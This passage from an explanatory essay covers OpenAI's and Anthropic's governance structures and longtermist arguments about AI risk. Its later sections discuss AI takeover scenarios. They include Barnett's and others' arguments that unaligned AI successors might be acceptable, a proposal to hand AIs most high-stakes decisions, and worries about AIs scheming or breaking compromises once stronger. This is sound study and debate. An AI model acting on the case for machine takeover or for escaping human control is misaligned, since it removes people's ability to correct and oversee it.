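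The emails hurt Musk's case more than they help OpenAI's. They show that he agreed to less openness and wanted a for-profit company that he would run, which makes his later outrage less convincing. But a charity owes its duties to the public, so if OpenAI did promise the public openness, Musk's emailed reply of "Yup" could not release it from that promise.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An appeal reached that court in the summer, but it came from a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. In Musk's own appeal, the judges would first have to decide whether he sued in time.

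### Who controls OpenAI now

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The restructuring also removed the cap on profits. When the deal closed, the nonprofit held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

OpenAI once planned to end its nonprofit's control. A coalition of critics objected in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that this control was essential to the charity's purpose, because it let OpenAI use market forces without being overwhelmed by them. OpenAI relented and dropped the plan in May 2025. The coalition replied in Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025) that this might be a step in the right direction, but that OpenAI had published too little to show what "control" would mean.

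The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), an agreement OpenAI signed with the state, describes part of the nonprofit's control over the company. The nonprofit holds "Class N" shares, which let it appoint and remove the company's directors, and the company's rules protect those shares against changes aimed at them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

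Somebody still has to decide which questions are about safety and which are commercial, and a single decision may be both. For example, releasing a model a month early to beat a competitor may also mean testing it for a month less. The boards of the nonprofit and the company also began with nearly the same members, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

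Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and designed a different arrangement, whose details became public when the company filed to sell shares in October 2026. It divides power between a trust and the founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can elect and remove a majority of the directors. On most other matters put to shareholders, including the election of the remaining directors, a single share held by a company that the seven founders own carries 50.1% of the votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that this leaves public shareholders with 49.9% together, however many shares they buy.

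| Arrangement | Who chooses the directors | What investors can earn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | The directors themselves | Nothing, as there are no shares |
| OpenAI, 2019 | The nonprofit's directors | A capped return, at most 100 times for the first investors |
| OpenAI, since October 2025 | The nonprofit | An uncapped return |
| Anthropic, October 2026 filing | The trust chooses most, and shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes, choose the rest | An uncapped return |

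No single founder controls Anthropic's special share the way Musk would have controlled OpenAI. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority decides, so four votes are needed. That number falls as founders leave, so two votes would be enough if only three founders remained. Two of the current seven, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings.

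If the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, companies once favoured this structure for resisting hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one meeting.

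On paper the trust has final say over who runs Anthropic, since a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive. But if the staff sided with the dismissed executive, the trust would face the same difficulty OpenAI's directors did in 2023. The founders would be in a stronger position than Altman was, because they would also hold most of the votes on anything that needed shareholder approval.

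## The relation to longtermism

Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on safety at OpenAI. Many of their colleagues there were early followers of effective altruism, as Karen Hao reports in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025). Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and arithmetic to look for ways to do the most good. Since the late 2010s, many of its members have also been *longtermists*, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

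Longtermists have a fairly clear view of how much risk people should accept to get advanced technology sooner, but they still disagree about whether machines could replace humanity without a great loss.

### The argument

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend a demanding version. The two Oxford philosophers argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, by which they mean everything more than about a century away. Their case runs roughly like this:

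1. A person's welfare counts equally, whenever that person lives.
2. Even allowing for the risk of extinction, we should expect far more people to live in the future than are alive today.
3. We can do things now that would improve the far future, and some of the effects would last.

Conclusion: when we decide how to spend money or careers, the best choices are those that do the most for the far future.

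Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future people by averaging over many possible futures, so the most populous futures account for most of the average. A 50% chance that humanity dies out soon only halves the expected number. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. Their most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that nobody ever settles space or creates a digital mind.

The effects of most decisions fade, so Greaves and MacAskill look for *persistent states*, conditions that the world would stay in for a very long time once it entered them. Extinction is one, because humans would be very unlikely to evolve again. Rule by a superintelligence might be another, because such a system would not age and could copy itself indefinitely.

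"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares spending on existential risks with buying mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, it assumes at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and supposes that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Each $100 then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, that saves an expected 100 lives, 4,000 times as many as the nets. If 10²⁴ are at stake, it saves an expected trillion.

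In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill concede that no hard evidence supports their figures for AI safety. Their figures for detecting asteroids are firmer, but on their cautious estimate of the future population, $100 spent on detection saves only 0.00003 lives, far fewer than the same money spent on malaria nets. Their argument therefore depends on either an enormous future population or a guess about how much safer money can make AI.

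The guess could be thousands of times too high without changing the conclusion, but the spending could also do harm. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest foundation in effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million, partly to influence its approach to safety. If OpenAI sped up a dangerous race, the grant may have increased the risk.

Even if helping the far future does the most good, people may not be obliged to do it. Greaves and MacAskill appeal to the principle that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and no serious moral prohibition applies. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a forum post, calls this principle extremely modest.

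Karri Heikkinen replies in a working paper that this principle conflicts with views on which small benefits to many people cannot simply add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. Suppose $4,000 could either save a child from malaria or very slightly lower the risk of extinction. Lowering the risk would give each future person only a minuscule chance of a life. Someone who compares people's claims one at a time would save the child, however many future people there might be.

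### Two lines of influence

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit reached longtermism's central idea independently of Silicon Valley. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years. He expected most people to think the opposite. Nick Beckstead developed the idea in his doctoral thesis at Rutgers, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013).

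Bostrom came to the subject of *Existential Risks* (2002) from the Extropians' side. He presented an early version in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute. The paper thanks Robin Hanson and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for comments, and Bill Joy for discussions. It cites Moravec, Kurzweil, Vinge, Drexler and Yudkowsky, but not Parfit. Bostrom did have some contact with academic ethics, since he had also talked to Peter Singer and drew on a book about human extinction by the philosopher John Leslie.

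The two lines of thought met a year later in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom still relied on Moravec, Kurzweil, Vinge and Drexler for claims about what technology might do, but he published in *Utilitas*, a journal of utilitarian philosophy, and thanked the ethicists John Broome and Roger Crisp. Greaves and MacAskill name this paper and Beckstead's thesis as precedents for their own argument, which is direct evidence of both influences.

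The people also worked together at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Its researchers included Beckstead, Anders Sandberg from the Extropians' circle, and Toby Ord, who had helped MacAskill start effective altruism. Bostrom spoke at the movement's 2015 San Francisco conference, EA Global, about what is lost when technology is delayed.

The Extropians' influence on longtermism is clearest in the dangers that longtermists worry about. MacAskill and Ord began by campaigning against global poverty, and someone who had read only Parfit might have gone on to worry mainly about nuclear war. Longtermism's moral premise is much older than the Extropians. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, wrote that the time at which people live does not affect the value of their happiness.

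Longtermism then returned to Silicon Valley with funding. Hao reports that effective altruists' funding for AI safety exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that per year over the previous seven years. Some of it came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose foundation Beckstead ran. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022, and he went to prison for fraud.

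### Lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asked how many people could be alive if humanity had already settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second:

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ people at any one time.

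If each digital mind lives for a century, a century's delay prevents 10³⁸ lives from ever beginning. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay prevents about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that digital minds are possible, he also made an estimate based on 10 billion biological people per star. That gives 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay then prevents more than 10 trillion lives.

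Bostrom rejected the conclusion that people should develop technology as fast as they can. Settling the galaxies one second earlier would do more good than almost any charity, which seems to favor speed, but he argued that people who hurry may never settle them at all.

Let *T* be the number of years for which the galaxies would stay usable, *p* the chance that humanity survives to settle them, and *d* the length of a delay. If every settled year is equally valuable, the future is worth *p*(*T* − *d*) on average. A delay that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point is worthwhile if

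(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) > *pT*,

which means that *d* must be less than 0.01*T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01).

Since *p* + 0.01 cannot exceed 1, the limit is always at least 1% of *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is only one billion, cutting risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of at least 10 million years, or nearly 20 million if the chance of survival starts at 50%. Nobody is proposing to wait that long, and a 100-year delay would use up only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. It would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of survival by only slightly more than that.

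But humanity could also die out while it waits. If other dangers add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, a ten-year delay adds one percentage point, which cancels the benefit of waiting. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because he thought it could help people deal with nanotechnology and other threats.

Longtermists have mostly kept the part of Bostrom's paper about risk. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in an effective altruist reference work, they typically use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from failing to expand into space, although Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss from delay.

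### Hurrying and stopping for good

According to Tegmark, Larry Page worried that paranoia about AI would delay the spread of digital life through the galaxy. Bostrom's figures imply that even someone who cared only about that spread should be patient, because a century's delay would matter very little compared with a failed attempt, which would lose everything. The same argument applies to the effective accelerationists, who want to hurry towards a future that would last billions of years.

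Longtermist arithmetic also counts against stopping AI development for good. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If humanity gave up advanced technology for ever, it might survive on Earth for a long time and still lose nearly all of its potential. Bostrom counted this as an existential disaster, and one of his examples was a world government that used surveillance to hold back progress permanently.

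For longtermists, a temporary pause does very little harm, but a permanent one is a catastrophe. It may be hard to know in advance whether a pause will be temporary, because a ban that works everywhere needs powerful institutions, which might never lift it. Joy's critics had a similar fear when they warned that relinquishment would lead to authoritarian control.

Bostrom preferred *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them, such as vaccines. This is close to Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment. But Bostrom also thought that if a country insisted on developing nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, and persuasion failed, other countries could be justified in attacking it first. Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres applies the same reasoning to AI.

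All this depends on counting people who might never exist. Bostrom also considered utilitarians who care only about people who are alive now or will exist whatever we do. For them, extinction would be terrible mainly because it would cut short the lives of existing people. They would also want technology to arrive soon enough to save those people from ageing, so they would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the certainty that delay would mean more deaths from old age. Max More had made much the same case against Joy, so his disagreement with longtermists about delay is partly about whose lives count.

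### Whether machines could carry on

Bostrom's definition of existential risk concerns intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever it is made of. If conscious machines replaced humans and flourished, intelligent life would continue and might fulfil its potential. Moravec could therefore have accepted the definition without changing his views on machines succeeding humans.

Bostrom listed a superintelligence that wipes out humankind among the ways Earth-originating intelligent life could suddenly go extinct. This was a slip, because the superintelligence would itself be intelligent life from Earth. In his example, a machine turns the whole solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. Because the machine survives, this is an existential disaster under his definition only if it wastes the future, so someone has to decide which futures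 are a waste.

Bostrom disagreed with Moravec about where competition would lead. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, he argued, and those that gave up play, art and other unproductive pursuits would outcompete the rest. The winners might not even be conscious. Bostrom called this kind of slow loss a "whimper". To prevent it, he suggested taxing the minds that devote everything to growth, much as Moravec had wanted to tax robot companies. But any society that refused to tax them would eventually outcompete the others, so he thought the plan might require a single authority over all societies.

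Ord took up the problem in *The Precipice* (2020), which defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. "Humanity" here includes any new moral agents that humans create. Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. This suggests that a machine that feels pleasure but cannot respond to moral reasons would be a poor successor.

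Greaves and MacAskill likewise use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. They point out that an AI takeover, unlike an asteroid impact, need not leave the universe empty. A superintelligence might settle other star systems in pursuit of its goals, creating vast numbers of AI workers. Whether this would be a catastrophe depends largely on how well those workers' lives go.

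### Good successors and bad ones

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, asked which unaligned AIs (those that do not try to do what people want) would still be good successors. To count as one, an AI had to be good enough that he would prefer giving it control of the world to a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must be worth more than 90% as much as an aligned AI.

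Christiano distinguished the question of whether an AI's own welfare matters from the question of whether we should be happy with what it would do with the universe. The case for succession tends to conflate the two. He wrote that people compare AI to children but could just as well compare it to a corporation, such as an automated PepsiCo that might spread through the galaxy maximising something like profit. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a LessWrong post about Christiano's essay, points out that real corporations operate under laws that governments can enforce. An AI that had taken over would have no such limits, which makes the comparison more worrying.

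Christiano thought some unaligned AIs would be good successors to humanity. His main example was a simulated civilisation that people would evolve, test for kindness and then put in charge of the real world. He admitted this was a wildly impractical way to build an AI. He would still have preferred an aligned AI, even if a promising successor were available, because it would let people keep thinking before doing anything irreversible.

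Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that someone who cares only about total welfare has no clear reason to prefer aligned AI. Companies train AI largely on human writing, so he thinks even unaligned systems will probably pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. He adds that these systems may be conscious and get satisfaction from reaching their goals. People who controlled aligned AI, he argues, would probably spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families, as they do now.

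This seriously challenges the usual longtermist case for AI safety, because preventing a takeover is worth only the difference in value between a human future and a machine one. Suppose again that each would last a billion years, and that a delay cuts the risk of a takeover by one percentage point.

| Value of the machines' future, compared with the human one | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
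| Nothing | About 10 million years |
| 90% | About 1 million years |
| 99.99% | About 1,000 years |
| 100% | None |

Even a slightly better future under humans would justify a long delay. But if the future were likely to be better under machines, the same reasoning would count against preventing the takeover. Barnett thinks there are good arguments on both sides. His opposition to a long pause makes more sense given his other main concern, the people alive now, who would miss the benefits of AI during the pause.

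Carl Shulman and Bostrom suggested a way to avoid the choice in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They argued that digital minds might turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans can, in which case a pure utilitarian would give them everything. But giving them 99.99% of resources and leaving humans 0.01% would be about 99.99% as good by utilitarian standards. It might also be nearly as good for humans as keeping everything, because 0.01% of the 10¹³ stars in Bostrom's earlier calculation is still a billion stars.

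The compromise works only if the digital minds honour it after they become stronger than humans.

### Surviving is not enough

MacAskill has since shifted his focus from whether civilisation survives to how good its future will be if it does. *Better Futures*, his 2025 series for Forethought, gives the hypothetical example of an 80% chance of surviving to a future only 10% as good as it could be. Removing every risk to survival would add 2% of the best possible value (20% of 10%). Making sure that a surviving civilisation flourished would add 72% (80% of the missing 90%), which is 36 times as much.

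The ratio depends on the assumption that an ordinary future would miss most of what is possible. If survivors could expect a future 80% as good as the best, preventing extinction and improving the future would each gain 16%. But anyone who accepts MacAskill's figures has to worry about what humans, and not only machines, would do with the universe.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further, arguing that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided that the AIs reason carefully about ethics and can change their minds. People rarely consult philosophers before deciding what to do, and often carry on with things they believe to be wrong. Small moral mistakes could also waste most of the future. For example, some philosophers think that any happy life makes the world better, while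 others think it does so only above a certain level of welfare. A universe full of barely happy minds could be ideal on the first view and bad on the second.

Bentham's Bulldog would first require strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming, and a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. Humans could keep control of nearby space. The proposal is more careful than Moravec's advice to bow out. However, good behaviour at a company may not show what an AI would do once nobody could remove it. The proposal also requires AIs to avoid locking in their present values, but handing them the legal system might still lock in their control.

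Testing and controlling such machines may also raise a moral problem. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if people create AIs whose interests matter, it will be extremely hard to keep those AIs from threatening humanity without mistreating them. Locking up a person for years to see whether they are trustworthy would normally be a serious wrong. Their argument supports waiting before building such AIs, which would protect both humans and the AIs.

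### Musk's "close match"

In an August 2022 tweet, Elon Musk shared MacAskill's announcement of his book *What We Owe the Future* and called it "a close match for my philosophy". Both men want humanity to survive for a very long time and eventually settle space, and both worry about falling birth rates. MacAskill worries because fewer people would mean fewer researchers and perhaps a long stagnation.

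The book cannot have inspired Musk's main projects, because he founded SpaceX twenty years before it was published. Bostrom is a more plausible influence. In August 2014, more than a year before OpenAI launched, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Musk and MacAskill differ about who should inherit the future. Musk embraced the label "speciesist", while MacAskill counts digital minds with moral status comparable to that of humans as part of humanity's future. Musk's argument for preserving consciousness is closer to MacAskill's view, since a conscious machine could preserve it too.

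A bigger difference is how Musk reasons about risk. He would not press a stop button because he thought abundance was the most likely outcome, but he has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–20%. Bostrom's calculation gives that chance enormous weight, even though it is not the most likely outcome. A longtermist would therefore need a better reason to refuse to press the button than that the most likely outcome is good, perhaps that the stop might be permanent or leave people exposed to other dangers.

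Musk's plan for Mars fits longtermism better, but it protects against only some dangers. A self-sufficient settlement might outlast an asteroid strike on Earth, but it would not be safe from hostile superintelligent machines, as Hassabis had warned Musk.

### One ideology?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, see all these views as parts of one ideology. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they named it with an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (the movement around Yudkowsky's writings), effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics, share members, money and a hope for a technological utopia, and drive the effort to build AGI. They also argue that talk of saving humanity distracts from the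 harm that AI companies do now.

Much of the overlap is real. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to Extropian circles, and Thiel funded both the Singularity Institute and DeepMind. Hao criticizes both the people who want to slow AI down and those who want to speed it up, writing that they were "preaching from the same bible". Both groups treated AGI as increasingly certain and wanted people like themselves to control it.

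But people in the bundle disagree about what to do. In January 2026 Yudkowsky and More, who would both belong to it, could not agree on whether people should build superintelligence at all. Bostrom's calculation is an argument against the accelerationists' hurry, and longtermists themselves disagree about whether a machine takeover would be a disaster. One cannot predict from the label whether someone will found an AI company or campaign to close one. The label is more useful for identifying shared assumptions, especially that AGI is possible and that the stakes are cosmic.

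The ideology only partly explains why companies are building AGI. It helps explain why the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI started when few others were interested. Google and Microsoft could see that AI might make money, whether or not they accepted any theory of humanity's cosmic future.

Gebru and Torres have some strong evidence for a connection with eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom included "dysgenic" pressures among the possible threats, suggesting that humanity might become less intelligent if intellectually accomplished people had fewer children than others. Eugenicists had commonly feared this, but Bostrom added that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was too slow for the effect to matter. In January 2023 he apologised for a message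 he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, in which he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur.

This history is a good reason to check longtermists' work for the same prejudices, but it does not refute their argument. Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars does not depend on anyone's intelligence or genes, and it would be no more or less sound if a eugenicist had thought of it. A critic has to show that a premise is false or that the reasoning leads to an unacceptable conclusion.

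Beckstead wrote in his thesis that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries have more innovation and their workers are more productive. He based this on the premise that effects on the far future matter most. Some critics connect the passage to eugenics, but his argument did not rely on it. Most effective altruists still direct their global health donations to poor countries, where the money saves far more lives.

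*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the academic book *Calamity Theory*, objects to Bostrom's scale of risks. By his definition, a disaster that causes mass suffering across the planet is not existential if humanity can recover. Bostrom had written that even the worst wars and plagues so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He acknowledged that they were tragic for the people affected, and he was right that humanity recovered. But a government that took the comparison literally could excuse almost any atrocity by claiming it made extinction slightly less likely. Greaves and MacAskill's principle gives some protection, because it applies only where there are no serious moral prohibitions. But Bostrom's argument for attacking first shows how strongly a large enough number can be used to argue against those prohibitions.
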